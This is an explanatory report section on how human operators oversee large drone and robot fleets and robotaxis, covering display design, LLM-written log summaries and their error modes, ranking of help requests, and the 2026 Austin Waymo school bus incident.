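The CCAST team, whose operators command by tactic, had to summarise a real fleet for a single person. *Immersive Interaction Interface (I3)* (Walker, Hamell and colleagues, 2023) describes the virtual-reality display the team developed over four years of field exercises. The operator wears a headset and looks down on a miniature model of the town and the vehicles moving around in it. In typical use, hundreds of updates arrived every second, and the developers had to decide in advance which ones the operator did not need.

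The team first imagined a virtual control room, with the model on a table and large screens on the walls. Operators had to turn around to find the right screen, and the text was hard to read from a distance. The team then removed the room and put most of the information in the model, next to the vehicle or building it described.

#### Grouping by task

Vehicles carrying out the same tactic appear as one group, with a coloured cloud around them. A panel to the operator's left lists each tactic in progress with its target, vehicles and current state, so five drones surveying a building take up one line instead of five.

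*Command and Control of a Large Scale Swarm Using Natural Human Interfaces* (Williamson, Taranta and colleagues, 2023) describes a different display from the same DARPA programme. It marks each tactic on a map in blue while it is in progress, green if it succeeds and red if it fails. The operator can click on a tactic to read its logs, or select a single robot to see its condition and camera picture.

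Grouping by task can hide problems, just as an average can. If drones 12, 41 and 77 belong to three groups of 20, the operator sees three surveys in progress. The line for each group should include the status of its worst-off drone, for example "School: 20 drones, 12 walls done, 1 drone low on charge".

#### Symbols that carry several readings

When the operator points at a vehicle in CCAST's model, a small symbol called a glyph appears. Its pictures and coloured bars show the vehicle's type, equipment, battery level, connection strength and current tactic, and whether it is real or simulated. A text panel adds the vehicle's call sign and the tactics it is carrying out.

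A trained operator can read such a glyph at a glance, but 100 of them would put 600 readings on the display. CCAST therefore shows the full glyph only on request. Otherwise, a simpler coloured marker shows whether a vehicle's data are up to date, whether it has a task and whether it is having trouble finding a clear path.

Some details seem unimportant until someone needs them, such as whether a vehicle is real or simulated. The developers had deliberately made the two kinds look the same. But the software sometimes chose a mix of real and simulated vehicles for a tactic, so the safety spotters on the ground didn't know how many drones to expect in the air. The team had to change the symbols so that the operator could easily tell the two kinds apart.

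#### Heat maps

A heat map divides an area into cells and colours each one by a number, such as how many drones it contains. CCAST's clouds can show a swarm's density in a similar way, in three dimensions. Williamson and colleagues' display has one coloured layer for the likely threat in each part of the map and another for how long ago a robot last visited. The second layer is particularly useful because, on a map that shows only what drones have found, a street without casualties looks the same as a street that no drone has searched.

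The size of the cells determines which details the map hides. A grid of 40 by 40 cells over a city 4 kilometres across has cells 100 metres wide. Over a city 20 kilometres across, each cell is 500 metres wide and may contain several streets, only one of which the drones have searched. The designer also has to choose how to combine the readings within a cell. An average works for coverage, but for battery charge the colour should show the lowest reading, or the map will have the same problem as the 62% average.

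#### Maps with adjustable detail

CCAST's display also shows more detail as the operator gets closer to part of the model. It shows hostile fighters and other hazards at any distance but civilians only from very close, and it hides tags that only help vehicles navigate. This made sense in an exercise about finding threats, but a city inspecting damaged buildings would want people visible from every distance.

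When operators move closer, they also see less of everything else. Walker and colleagues found that this was a major reason operators lost awareness of the wider mission when they had to control single vehicles. Saved viewpoints let them jump between parts of the town, but a sudden jump could leave them disoriented and needing time to work out where they were.

#### Event feeds and spoken alerts

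In CCAST, a strip at the top of the operator's view always shows the state of the connection and the number of vehicles of each type. In an example from Adams and colleagues, it shows 49 drones and 20 ground robots. Below the counts, short messages about new discoveries and lost vehicles appear only when there is something to report. A feed like this is good for noticing changes but poor for understanding the current situation, because an old message may describe a problem that is still unsolved. A separate panel lists known hazards and shows whether a vehicle is already dealing with each one.

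The system also made spoken announcements, such as "Surveil failed", and played a sound when a vehicle found something. The sound was very useful when discoveries were rare but annoying when they were frequent. If each alert lasted three seconds, 20 discoveries a minute would fill the whole minute. In the field, operators often ignored the audio because the rooms were noisy and they had to talk to the safety crew and other colleagues. An urgent alert should therefore also appear on the display and stay there until someone has dealt with it.

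#### What the field exercises showed

Operators issued an average of 147 tactics per shift in the final exercise, compared with 33 in an earlier one, and assigned tasks to more vehicles. Walker and colleagues attribute this mostly to quicker menus and better mission plans, but think that less clutter and a running count of idle vehicles probably helped. The final exercise was also much longer, giving the team more time to refine its procedures. Nobody ran the same missions without the new displays, so how much each change contributed is unknown.

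The count of idle vehicles included some that had broken down without the software detecting it and others that operators were keeping in reserve. An operator who saw 30 idle vehicles might have had only 20 to send. Separate counts for vehicles that were ready, in reserve and not responding would have been more useful.

Undetected failures caused trouble throughout the programme. Operators learned from experience which vehicles were unreliable, then chose others by name because they didn't trust the software to avoid the bad ones. They also had to remember how inaccurate each vehicle's reported position was likely to be. The team eventually placed a warning icon above any vehicle whose data indicated a known type of fault. Walker and colleagues, who had built group displays first, conclude that designers should probably start with displays for single vehicles and add group displays as the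 automation becomes more reliable. Their experience strongly supports this recommendation.

### Group views and individual views

Divband Soorati, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Designing a User-Centered Interaction Interface for Human–Swarm Teaming*, asked 100 people online which view they preferred. Each person watched a 35-second video of 50 simulated drones as black dots, then another in which a heat map showed their density. They rated both displays and chose one for each of seven situations:

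| Situation | Preferred individual drones | Preferred the heat map |
|---|---|---|
| A larger swarm | 21 | 79 |
| Little time | 28 | 72 |
| Showing movement and coverage | 31 | 69 |
| Plenty of time | 43 | 57 |
| Limited communication | 43 | 57 |
| Being open with the operator | 44 | 56 |
| Detecting errors | 74 | 26 |

The middle three differences in preference, from plenty of time to openness, are small enough to be chance. The heat map also received higher ratings for usability and acceptance. But everyone saw the dots first, so some of the heat map's advantage may come from people being used to the task by the second video. More importantly, the participants only watched and didn't have to find a faulty drone or make a decision, so the study measured which display they thought would help them.

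Still, it makes sense that most wanted to see individual drones when detecting errors. If one of 50 drones stops moving, a density map hardly changes, but a dot that has stopped stands out among moving ones. Divband Soorati and colleagues suggest using the heat map as the main display and adding individual drones as a diagnostic tool. Hunt and colleagues make a similar point about diagnosing faults, but they cite this study for it, so it isn't separate evidence.

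The researchers then built an interface with two heat maps. One shows where the drones believe there is a disaster, and the other shows how confident they are about each place, which depends on how recently a drone visited it. The operator can click a place on the second map to lower its confidence, which attracts drones to it. Fifteen computer scientists tried this with 15 simulated drones and a disaster area that moved. They also tried selecting drones one at a time and giving each a target.

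Both methods produced a more accurate map of the disaster than the drones did on their own, with almost no difference between the two methods. The paper states that selecting individual drones takes much more mental effort, but it doesn't report measuring this. The claim is plausible for a large swarm, where selecting every drone takes minutes. But the experiment used 15 drones, and it shows only that people lost little or no accuracy by working with areas instead of individual drones.

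Designers have few other results to go on. *Human-Swarm Partnerships*, a systematic review of 55 articles, found that very little design guidance is available.

### FleetScape: a table with supporting views

The FleetScape experiment provides better evidence on what a summary leaves out, because the researchers tested what pilots knew. FleetScape's display, like CCAST's, has a miniature model at its centre, in this case of five buildings. The pilot's selected drone appears in full detail, and the others appear as simple markers. Xu and colleagues had planned to use the model alone, but pilots also wanted a stable overview. The final version adds a flat overhead map, a board with a line of text about each drone's condition, and sounds for warnings and landings.

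Pilots mostly watched the model to follow progress and turned to the board when an alert came. They used the flat map as a second overview, for instance when they couldn't tell which way to turn the model. When drones flew close together, pilots had trouble selecting a moving one in the model and had to find it on the board instead. Every switch between views took the pilot's attention away from the drones.

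The six pilots, five of them licensed, each completed one seven-minute mission with each fleet size, in varying order. The researchers paused each mission three times, hid the display and asked six questions. Three were about the mission, such as which buildings had drones working on them, how many had finished surfaces and which would be finished next. The other three were about the drones: how many had stopped their automatic work, why, and how many more were likely to stop within a minute. A score of 1 is perfect:

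| Awareness | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission: noticing | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Mission: understanding | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Mission: anticipating | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Drones: noticing | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Drones: understanding | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Drones: anticipating | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.61 |

On average, pilots' awareness of the mission fell only slightly, from 0.76 with 5 drones to 0.70 with 15, while their awareness of the drones' condition fell much further. The model evidently gave pilots a good overall picture of the work but didn't help them keep track of which drones were in trouble.

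Some of these results may come from the design of the test. With 15 drones and only five buildings, a pilot could score well on the first question by naming every building, which might explain why that score rose. Simulated losses of the satellite signal also became more common as the fleet grew, so pilots had to remember more stopped drones as well as watch more drones. The small changes between 10 and 15 drones mean little because there were only six pilots and they differed widely.

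The study compared fleet sizes but not displays, so it can't show whether FleetScape is better than an ordinary screen. Its most useful contribution to design may be the pilots' accounts of how they worked. With the larger fleets, one pilot kept going through a mental checklist of whether the drones were well spread out, how many surfaces were nearly done, whether a warning had sounded and how the batteries were. Software could do most of that checking and display the results in one place. Two pilots also asked for the drones to be grouped, for example by building, which is close to CCAST's grouping by task.

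### Summaries written by language models

Language models can summarise a fleet's logs in a few plain sentences. An operator starting a shift could read "Drones have finished 212 of 400 buildings. Three drones near the river can't get home on their remaining charge" instead of studying several displays. *LLM4Log* (2026), a review of research on language models and software logs, lists handovers between engineers, incident reports and quick overviews of a situation among the uses of such summaries. Fleet logs, like those of computer systems, contain far too much for anyone to read, but they differ in that they record vehicles that move and can hurt people.

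#### How logs become text

The most effective systems in the review don't give the model raw logs. For the earthquake drones, the process might have four steps:

1. Software selects a period, such as the last ten minutes, which contains 1.2 million readings.
2. It applies rules to find events, such as a drone leaving its street or falling behind schedule.
3. It groups similar events, as with alarms, into a single line with a count, a place and a list of drones.
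4. The language model turns the remaining lines, perhaps 40 of them, into a paragraph.

Without the second and third steps, the model would have to process about six million words, at five words per reading. Most of the selection also happens in these steps. If no rule detects the vibration from a cracked rotor, the model never receives that information and can't mention it, however capable it is.

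Operators can also ask questions, such as "Which drones can't get home?" The model can translate the question into a database search, which ordinary software then runs on the current data. This is safer than answering from the paragraph the model has already written, because anything missing from that paragraph would also be missing from the answer. The answer should include the search in plain words, for example "drones that will land with less than 5% charge", so that an operator who meant something else can see the misunderstanding.

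Questions about the past, present and future need different sources. The log can show when drone 41 turned back, and the latest reading can show where it is. Any answer about whether it will reach home is a forecast and should be presented as one.

#### What can go wrong

| Error | Example | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | "Inspections are going well", with no mention of three low batteries | A fixed rule puts every critical alarm above the text |
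| Invention | "Drone 41 turned back because of wind", when the log records only the turn | Each sentence links to the data behind it |
| False confidence | "Drone 12 is hovering", based on a reading 40 seconds old | Software adds the age of the data |
| Delay | A correct description of a situation that has since changed | The text displays its time and disappears when it is too old |

If the model writes ten sentences every five minutes, it writes 960 in an eight-hour shift. Even if 99% of them are correct, the operator reads about ten false statements per shift and can't tell them from the true ones by their wording.

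Delay matters most in an emergency. If the model takes 12 seconds to write a paragraph and the operator takes 15 to read it, a drone flying at 15 metres a second has covered 405 metres since the data were current. Text is therefore better suited to handovers and planning than to the next few seconds of flight, when a moving symbol on a map is quicker.

#### How researchers measure the errors

*Defining and Monitoring Complex Robot Activities via LLMs and Symbolic Reasoning* (2025) addresses omissions in what a robot tells its user. The user could question the robot at any moment during its task. The researchers ran 90 experiments across three cases and scored the robot's statements for completeness. A score of 1 means that someone could use the statements to reconstruct everything that was true in the robot's model of its task at the time in question.

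Completeness is a useful measure of a summary, but like the battery average, it can hide a few low batteries. If a summary conveys 97 of 100 true facts and the missing three are the low batteries, it is 97% complete and dangerously misleading. A summary can also be 100% complete while adding five false claims or repeating the entire log.

*From Robot Execution Traces to Monitoring Graphs* (2026) compares descriptions written by language models with correct descriptions of what a robot did. Software converts each description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, called a vector. It then measures how closely the two vectors, g and m, point in the same direction:

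similarity = (g · m) / (|g| × |m|)

For example, the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) each have a length of 5. Multiplying their matching numbers and adding the results gives 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24, so their similarity is 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96, where 1 would mean exactly the same direction. Vectors used in practice have hundreds of numbers.

Similarity scoring can assess many summaries without a human reader and allows for correct descriptions in different words, but it is a weak test for safety. "Drone 41 has landed safely" and "Drone 41 has not landed safely" share nearly all their words and may well receive a high similarity score, although the second may report a crash that the operator needs to investigate. *LLM4Log* notes that some researchers have people score a model's interpretations of logs by hand, because automatic measures alone don't capture whether the text is correct and useful.

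A city should measure the summary errors that could affect its decisions. It could insert 100 critical events into recorded logs and count how many the summaries leave out. It should also check a sample of sentences against the data, and record how old the information is by the time an operator has read it. Even if the summaries include all 100 events, the true omission rate could be as high as 3%, so this test alone can't justify relying on the model for critical alarms.

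#### Links and fixed rules

Linking each sentence to its source data lets an operator check a surprising statement in seconds. Clicking on "three drones can't get home" might open those drones' battery readings and positions. Software can also check the links and remove any sentence that has none or whose numbers differ from the data. An even simpler method is to have software insert the numbers and the model write only the words around them.

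Links don't reveal what a summary leaves out, so the city also needs fixed rules that don't involve the language model. For example, whenever a drone will run out of charge before it can land safely, ordinary software should immediately raise an alarm and keep it on the display. The model can explain or group these alarms, but it shouldn't be able to delay or remove them. Like any detector, these rules will produce false alarms, so the city should reserve them for conditions where a missed alarm could hurt someone.

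### Explaining why a swarm acts as it does

An accurate summary can still puzzle an operator if it doesn't explain why the vehicles are behaving as they are. If 20 drones suddenly leave a street they were inspecting, the operator needs to know whether they are avoiding smoke, following a faulty signal or obeying an earlier order, because each requires a different response.

*Outlining the design space of eXplainable swarm (xSwarm)* (2023) used a questionnaire for 26 swarm experts to work out what a swarm should be able to explain. It treats an explanation as a response to an unexpected event or a failure. This limit is sensible because the operator of a large fleet could not keep up with explanations of every change. If each of 100 drones changes course once every five minutes and each explanation takes 10 seconds to read, the operator would have 200 seconds of reading every minute.

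An explanation of one drone's behaviour may also fail to explain the group's. If drone 12 turned left because its neighbour did, and the neighbour turned because of another drone, the operator could read 20 correct explanations without learning what started the movement. To find the cause, software could replay the event in a simulation, removing one possible cause each time. If the swarm leaves the street in every replay except the one without smoke, the smoke is the likely reason. This takes time, and the simulation has to behave like the real swarm. A language model that only reads the log could produce an equally convincing explanation by guessing.

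Sometimes a much simpler explanation is enough. CCAST's vehicles occasionally seemed to ignore a new order because they were still carrying out one with a higher priority. Walker and colleagues let the operator point at a vehicle to see its queue of tactics. The operator could then recognise the cause without reading an explanation, and vehicles that behaved as expected added nothing to the display.

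Explanations can also make it harder to follow the rest of the fleet. *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Agrawal and Cleland-Huang, 2021) describes a tension between explaining the behaviour of several drones in detail and keeping the operator aware of the situation. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang studied this with inexperienced and expert drone operators and developed initial design guidelines. In FleetScape, an extra layer of information confused one pilot. The model displayed both the drones' planned inspection points and a cloud of points from their scans, and the pilot mixed up the two and became unsure what the drones were doing.

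Conversation might let operators ask for only the explanations they need. Humann and colleagues describe a US Army project in which a virtual person on a screen spoke with the operator on behalf of drones and ground robots during a simulated wildfire rescue. Hidden people controlled both the virtual person and the drones, so the project could collect examples of how operators phrase questions and orders, but it didn't test whether software could respond correctly.

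People may like explanations that don't improve their decisions, so the value of explanations is easy to overestimate. The random forecast in the drone delivery experiment suggests a good test. One group of operators would get the software's real explanations, a second would get plausible but wrong ones, and a third would get none. If the first two groups decide equally well, operators are not using the content of the explanations. If the second group does worse than the third, operators are relying on the explanations, and wrong ones can harm their decisions.

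## Choosing which vehicle needs attention and what to ask

An operator can help only one vehicle at a time, even when they know what the whole fleet is doing. When several vehicles need help at once, software has to choose which request the operator sees first. It also has to present the operator with a question, and a badly worded question can produce a wrong answer.

### Ranking by the loss a person can prevent

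The simplest rule is to answer requests in the order they arrive. This works if they are about equally important and can all wait. Otherwise the software should consider how much harm will follow if nobody helps, how much time is left, and how much a person can improve the outcome. Designers can easily overlook the last factor. A drone with a failing motor may be the most serious problem in the fleet, but if it will probably crash whatever the operator does, the operator can do more good by helping another vehicle.

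One formula combines the harm with the improvement:

expected loss avoided = L × (p − q)

L is the loss if things go wrong, p is the probability of that loss without help, and q is the probability with help. Suppose three of the earthquake drones request help within a second of each other, in this order:

| Drone | Problem | Loss | Risk without help | Risk with help | Expected loss avoided | Help must be complete within |
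|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hovering, stuck behind scaffolding | $200 | 100% | 0% | $200 | 10 minutes |
| 2 | Failing motor | $20,000 | 90% | 85% | $1,000 | 45 seconds |
| 3 | Drifting towards a power line | $10,000 | 50% | 5% | $4,500 | 55 seconds |

Each drone needs 30 seconds of help, so the operator can help drone 2 or drone 3 in time, but not both. The result depends on the rule:

| Rule | Order | Helped in time | Expected loss avoided |
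|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 1, 2, 3 | Drone 1 | $200 |
| Largest possible loss first | 2, 3, 1 | Drones 2 and 1 | $1,200 |
| Least time left first | 2, 3, 1 | Drones 2 and 1 | $1,200 |
| Largest expected loss avoided first | 3, 2, 1 | Drones 3 and 1 | $4,700 |

The estimates can be rough. Drone 3 ranks above drone 2 as long as help lowers drone 3's risk by more than 10 percentage points, and the estimate in the table is 45.

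Ranking by expected loss avoided can still give a poor order if the software ignores deadlines. If drone 3 had 70 seconds instead of 55, the operator could help drone 2 first and still reach drone 3 in time, avoiding $5,700 in expected losses. Ideally, the software would compare every possible order, but while three requests have only six orders, 15 have 1.3 trillion, so a large fleet needs a shortcut. One is to rank requests by the loss avoided per second of help, which favours quick answers that prevent large losses.

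The risk of leaving a request unanswered is the hardest number to estimate. If operators answer every request about power lines, the city has no record of what happens when they don't. It could estimate the risk from simulations, or from past cases in which no operator was free. It also has to decide how to weigh injuries against money. Many people would object to putting both on one scale, which the city could avoid by always ranking requests that involve a danger to people above the rest.

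Any ranking can leave a minor request waiting indefinitely if more important ones keep arriving. A passenger in a stopped robotaxi may be in no danger, but an hour's wait is much worse than a minute's. The estimated loss should therefore grow with the wait, so that every request eventually reaches the top of the ranking.

### Scaled autonomy: learning from an operator's choices

Software can also learn a ranking from an operator's choices of which robots to help. In *Scaled Autonomy*, Swamy, Reddy and colleagues (2019) noted that people choose well when they have only a few robots to watch. They recorded an operator's choices among 4 robots, trained a model on those choices, and used the model to choose among 12.

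The model gives each robot a score for how useful it would be to take control of it. It assumes that the operator usually picks the robot with the highest score but sometimes picks another:

P(robot i) = e^(score of i) / sum of e^(score) over all robots

If four robots have scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0, for example, the operator would pick them with probabilities of 61%, 22%, 8% and 8%. Training adjusts the scores until they fit the choices the operator made. With the larger fleet, the software then gives the operator control of the robot with the highest score.

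The formula treats each choice as a comparison. The researchers also tried a simpler model that sorted situations by whether the operator had stepped in. When two robots are in trouble and the operator helps one, this model treats the other as fine. In tests with a simulated operator whose true preferences were known, the comparison model picked the right robot out of 12 in 79% of cases, while the simpler model did so in only 32%. The simulated operator scored each robot by the improvement to expect from taking over, much the same principle as the ranking above.

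Twelve people then guided 12 simulated robots through hazardous rooms in a video game. They did significantly better when the software chose the robot than when they chose it themselves. They also found the task easier with the software, rating their agreement that it was easy at 4.5 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.9 without it. They felt more successful with the software too, but after they saw their scores, the difference was small enough to be chance.

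The learned rankings differed from person to person. One participant's model ranked robots near the goal higher, because that person's robots tended to fail there, while another's ranked robots near the packs that restored their health higher. A city that trained a model on one operator would therefore need to check it before using it for others. Swamy and colleagues also acknowledge that if the operator ranks robots poorly, the model can at best match that ranking. And because the model scores each robot separately, it can't learn that two otherwise safe drones are dangerous when they are close to each other.

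### Interactive fleet learning: a few people and many robots

*Scaled Autonomy* has one operator, and its software chooses robots for that person alone. Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*, studied how to divide several people among many robots that also learn from the help. All the robots run the same software, so when a person shows one of them how to get past an obstacle, the others learn it too. The software assigns people as follows:

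1. It gives every robot a priority score.
2. Anyone who is resetting a stuck robot finishes the job.
3. Anyone who is controlling a robot stays with it for a minimum time, and longer if its priority remains high.
4. Each free person goes to the robot with the highest priority that has no help yet.
5. A robot with a priority of zero gets no help, even if someone is free.

One scoring method for robot fleets puts stuck robots first, then robots that are unsure what to do, then robots at risk of getting stuck. Early in training, however, it leaves stuck robots waiting because demonstrations teach the fleet more than resets do. This delay is acceptable in simulation but not when a car is stopped across a junction.

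Hoque and colleagues measured success by the return on human effort. With M people and N robots, it is:

return = (M / N) × successes / (1 + human time)

The measure counts human time in units of 100 time steps. If 10 people help 100 robots complete 5,000 tasks and spend 49 units of time on it, the return is 0.1 × 5,000 / (1 + 49) = 10. If the robots learn to complete as many tasks with 24 units of help, the return doubles to 20. The measure rewards software that stops requesting help when the robots no longer need it, but it doesn't account for harm. A fleet that requested slightly less help and crashed more often as a result could still score well if it completed its tasks.

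In the main experiment, 10 supervisors oversaw 100 simulated robots that had to walk on two legs, walk on four legs, or turn a cube in one hand. The new method's return was up to 8.8 times that of the alternatives, which included assigning help at random. The advantage was smaller on the cube task, where a robot was likely to drop the cube again after being reset.

The supervisors in that experiment were programs. When two people remotely helped four real robot arms push a block, the new method was only slightly better than the others. Hoque and colleagues suggest this is because people are less consistent than programs. If two ways of pushing the block are equally good, people sometimes choose one and sometimes the other, which raises the robot's uncertainty and makes it request help it doesn't need. Operators of a real fleet vary in the same way, so the result with four arms is probably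 a better guide to what a city could expect than the factor of 8.8.

By 2026, *HECTOR* had developed the idea differently. Wang and colleagues cite both studies but argue that many existing approaches give operators little help with checking and changing plans during a mission, which can force them back to remote control. *HECTOR*'s operator manages whole missions, which leaves fewer choices to make, but a ranking is still needed because individual drones still get into trouble.

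Vehicle companies publish little about how they rank requests. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) lists the ability to prioritise among the skills the truck company Aurora wants in its operators, which suggests that operators make some of these choices themselves. In reply to the same inquiry from Senator Markey, Tesla wrote that its software assigns operators to vehicles, and Waymo wrote that it matches each request with an available operator certified for that type of question. Because of certification, the most urgent request may have to wait for a qualified operator.

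### When to interrupt

If the ranking changes every second, the operator could keep switching between drones without finishing anything. Suppose an operator has 10 seconds of work left on one drone when another requests help. Switching takes 15 seconds and solving the new problem takes 30. The second problem is solved after 55 seconds if the operator finishes the first task, or after 45 if the operator switches immediately. The software should therefore interrupt only if the second problem must be solved within 45 to 55 seconds, because with more time the operator can finish the first task, and with less the help will come too late anyway. Switching back to the first drone after an interruption takes another 15 seconds.

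The minimum intervention time in *Fleet-DAgger* is a simple protection against constant switching between robots. Hoque and colleagues set it at five time steps in the simulations and three with the real arms. They assumed that people understand every robot's situation perfectly and switch without delay, so the experiments don't measure the delays or misunderstandings that interruptions can cause.

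Swamy and colleagues first tried highlighting the robot that most needed help and letting the operator choose, but people in the pilot study found this confusing and preferred the software to switch them automatically. The FleetScape pilots disliked having their display move automatically to a drone because it disrupted their awareness of the mission. The reactions may have differed because Swamy's robots worked in separate places, so operators had no wider scene to lose track of. For drones that share a street, it is probably safer to announce the switch and keep the map in view.

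Many interruptions may also be avoidable. Waymo wrote in its reply to the senator that its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before an operator answers, and that a car may send a request even when it can confidently proceed. Suppose the cars resolve 80 of every 100 requests within five seconds. If they waited five seconds before sending each request, operators would see 20 requests instead of 100, but would answer those 20 five seconds later. That delay is reasonable for a car stopped behind a delivery van, but a car blocking an ambulance should send its request immediately.

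### The school bus in Austin

A request can go wrong even if it reaches the right operator in time. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a car that encounters an unusual pattern of traffic cones and asks which lane they close. The operator can watch live video from the car's outside cameras, see a three-dimensional model of what the car has detected, and rewind the recording.

On 12 January 2026 an operator gave one of these cars a wrong answer, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). At about 7:55 am a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up pupils. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms, the signs that swing out from its side, were extended. Texas law requires drivers in both directions to stop in this situation.

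1. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped, before any other vehicle did.
2. Three cars passed the bus in the lane next to it.
3. The Waymo sent an operator the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. Another car passed the bus, in the lane to the Waymo's right.
5. The operator, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
6. The Waymo drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, and the car behind it followed.

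Nobody was hurt. The car was right to stop and to treat the situation as uncertain, and it would have complied with the law if it had stayed where it was.

#### What investigators have and haven't established

The account dates from 3 March 2026 and is preliminary. The board reports that the operator's answer was wrong but has not named a probable cause, so the headline of School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) overstates its findings. The board also hasn't published what the operator could see, how long they took, or whether the car's own software still detected the stop arms when it drove off. Koopman, who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, warns against guessing the final report's conclusions. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected that report to take 12 to 24 months,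 so it may not appear until 2027 or 2028.

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked whether the operator had a US driver's licence and whether a slow connection had delivered an outdated picture. Neither seems a likely explanation. The office is concerned about the licences of Waymo's overseas operators, and this operator was in Michigan. Waymo's average delay to its US centres is 150 milliseconds, though it could have been much longer that morning.

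An earlier fault in Waymo's software had led cars to pass school buses even without wrong advice from an operator. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), cars that had stopped for a bus sometimes calculated that they were in its way and drove on to clear the road. Waymo had updated every affected car by 17 November 2025, eight weeks before the incident on East Oltorf Street. The update stopped the software from prioritizing the bus's progress over the duty to wait, but a wrong answer from an operator could still lead a car to pass a bus.

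The problem has continued. *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Coglianese, 2026) reports that NHTSA opened a new inquiry on 9 November 2026 into whether the update was adequate. Most of the incidents under examination happened after November 2025. The agency has not yet determined their causes, so it is unclear how many involved an operator. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) counts 19 violations recorded by schools in Austin and six in Atlanta, and adds that Waymo reports no school bus citation since March. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

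#### Wording

The question covered both whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active. So a "No" could mean that the vehicle was another kind of bus, that it was a school bus with its lights off, or that the operator saw only some other light, such as a turn signal. The question also left out the stop arms and the fact that the car would drive on after a "No".

A better version might be "Are red lights flashing or is a stop arm out? The car will pass the bus if you choose Neither", with the answers "Yes", "Neither" and "Can't tell". Without "Can't tell", an operator with a poor view has to guess. This wording could have prevented the mistake in Austin if the operator misread the question. If they understood it but misjudged the picture, the new wording would have helped only if they had been willing to choose "Can't tell".

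#### Context

Flashing lights are easy to miss in a still picture. If a light is on for a quarter of each cycle, a single frame has a 75% chance of showing it dark, and four frames from random moments have a 32% chance of all showing it dark. A few seconds of video would show whether the lights were flashing. Waymo's operators can rewind the recording, but the board hasn't reported whether this operator did. Waymo and the Austin school district have since been testing how the buses' light patterns appear to the cars, according to School Bus Fleet.

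Other information could help the operator even if the picture were no better. Koopman mentions that online software tracks the positions of school buses, so the question could have included a note that a bus was due to stop on that street. Four other drivers had passed the bus before the operator answered, which was misleading. If the operator took this as a sign that the bus wasn't loading, more footage of the traffic would have made the mistake more likely.

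#### A second opinion

If operators wrongly answer "No" in 2% of cases and make their mistakes independently, two operators will both be wrong in only 0.04% of cases, or 1 in 2,500. But some mistakes have a common cause. If half of them come from pictures that would mislead anyone, the second operator will usually repeat those mistakes, and both will be wrong in about 1% of cases. The second operator should therefore get a different view or a longer recording, and shouldn't see the first answer.

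In this case only a "No" needs checking, because a wrong "Yes" just makes the car wait. Checking every answer would double the work. Checking a "No" takes a few extra seconds, a small delay compared with the risk to a child crossing the road.

### Agreeing with the machine

People who check a machine's suggestions tend to accept them too easily, which is known as automation bias. This is a particular risk when the operator only approves actions that the vehicle proposes. May Mobility, for example, told the senator that its operators suggest driving choices, or approve ones the vehicle proposes, when those choices go beyond the vehicle's pre-approved behaviour.

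The drone delivery experiment shows that people readily act on a random forecast, but its participants had no way to check the forecast, while a remote operator can look at the street. The Austin case doesn't look like automation bias, because the question suggested a school bus with active signals and an operator who agreed automatically would have answered "Yes".

An operator's overall accuracy can hide the habit. If a vehicle's suggestions are right 95% of the time, an operator who approves all of them is also right 95% of the time but never catches a mistake. At Tesla, trained staff review a random selection of requests for help. This is useful, but a random sample of 100 of that operator's approvals would contain only about five wrong suggestions. A company can learn more by mixing in recorded cases in which it knows the suggestion is wrong. An operator who approves 12 out of 20 such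 cases is missing more than half of the vehicle's mistakes.

The wording of a question can also affect whether the operator checks the scene. An operator has to look at the road to answer "Which lane do the cones close?" but can agree to "The cones close the left lane. Correct?" without looking. Open questions take longer to answer, so it makes sense to save them for cases where a mistake could hurt someone and to use confirmations for matters such as whether a passenger has left a bag behind.

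### When a vehicle should reject advice

All seven companies assured the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but the office argues that the Austin case casts doubt on that assurance. Aurora's trucks act on a suggestion only if they can find a safe way to do so, according to Interiano. May Mobility's vehicles can reject, adjust or delay a suggested route. Waymo says it checks before every software release that its cars reject unsafe paths, and it has published a video in which a car waits to follow a suggested route because a cyclist is about to cross it.

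When an operator suggests a path, as with the cyclist, the car can compare it with the obstacles its sensors detect. In Austin, the operator instead answered a factual question the car was unsure about. The road past the bus may well have been clear, in which case a collision check would have found nothing wrong with driving on. To reject the answer, the car needed to compare it with its own evidence about the bus and the law.

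One way to do this is to treat the answer as evidence instead of as a decision. Suppose the car's sensors suggest a 90% chance that the signals are active. Operators wrongly answer "No" in 2% of cases with active signals, and correctly answer "No" in 98% of cases without them. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is:

(0.9 × 0.02) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) = about 16%

That is far too high for the car to pass. A second, independent "No" would reduce it to about 0.4%. Whether that is low enough depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If waiting another minute costs $1 and passing a loading bus costs an average of $1,000 in fines and risk to children, the car should pass only when the chance that the bus is loading is below 0.1%. At 0.4%, it should wait even though two operators have told it to go, since the bus will probably leave soon.

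Rejecting advice can also do harm. If a car mistakes steam from a drain for a solid obstacle, it might refuse to move out of a fire engine's way, however many operators tell it to. The vehicle should require more evidence for advice that increases the danger than for advice that reduces it. It should normally obey an instruction to stop at once, except in places such as railway crossings. If it rejects an instruction to move, it should immediately tell the operator why, so they can send clearer information about the situation, suggest another path or call someone to the scene.

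## Measuring and managing the operator's workload

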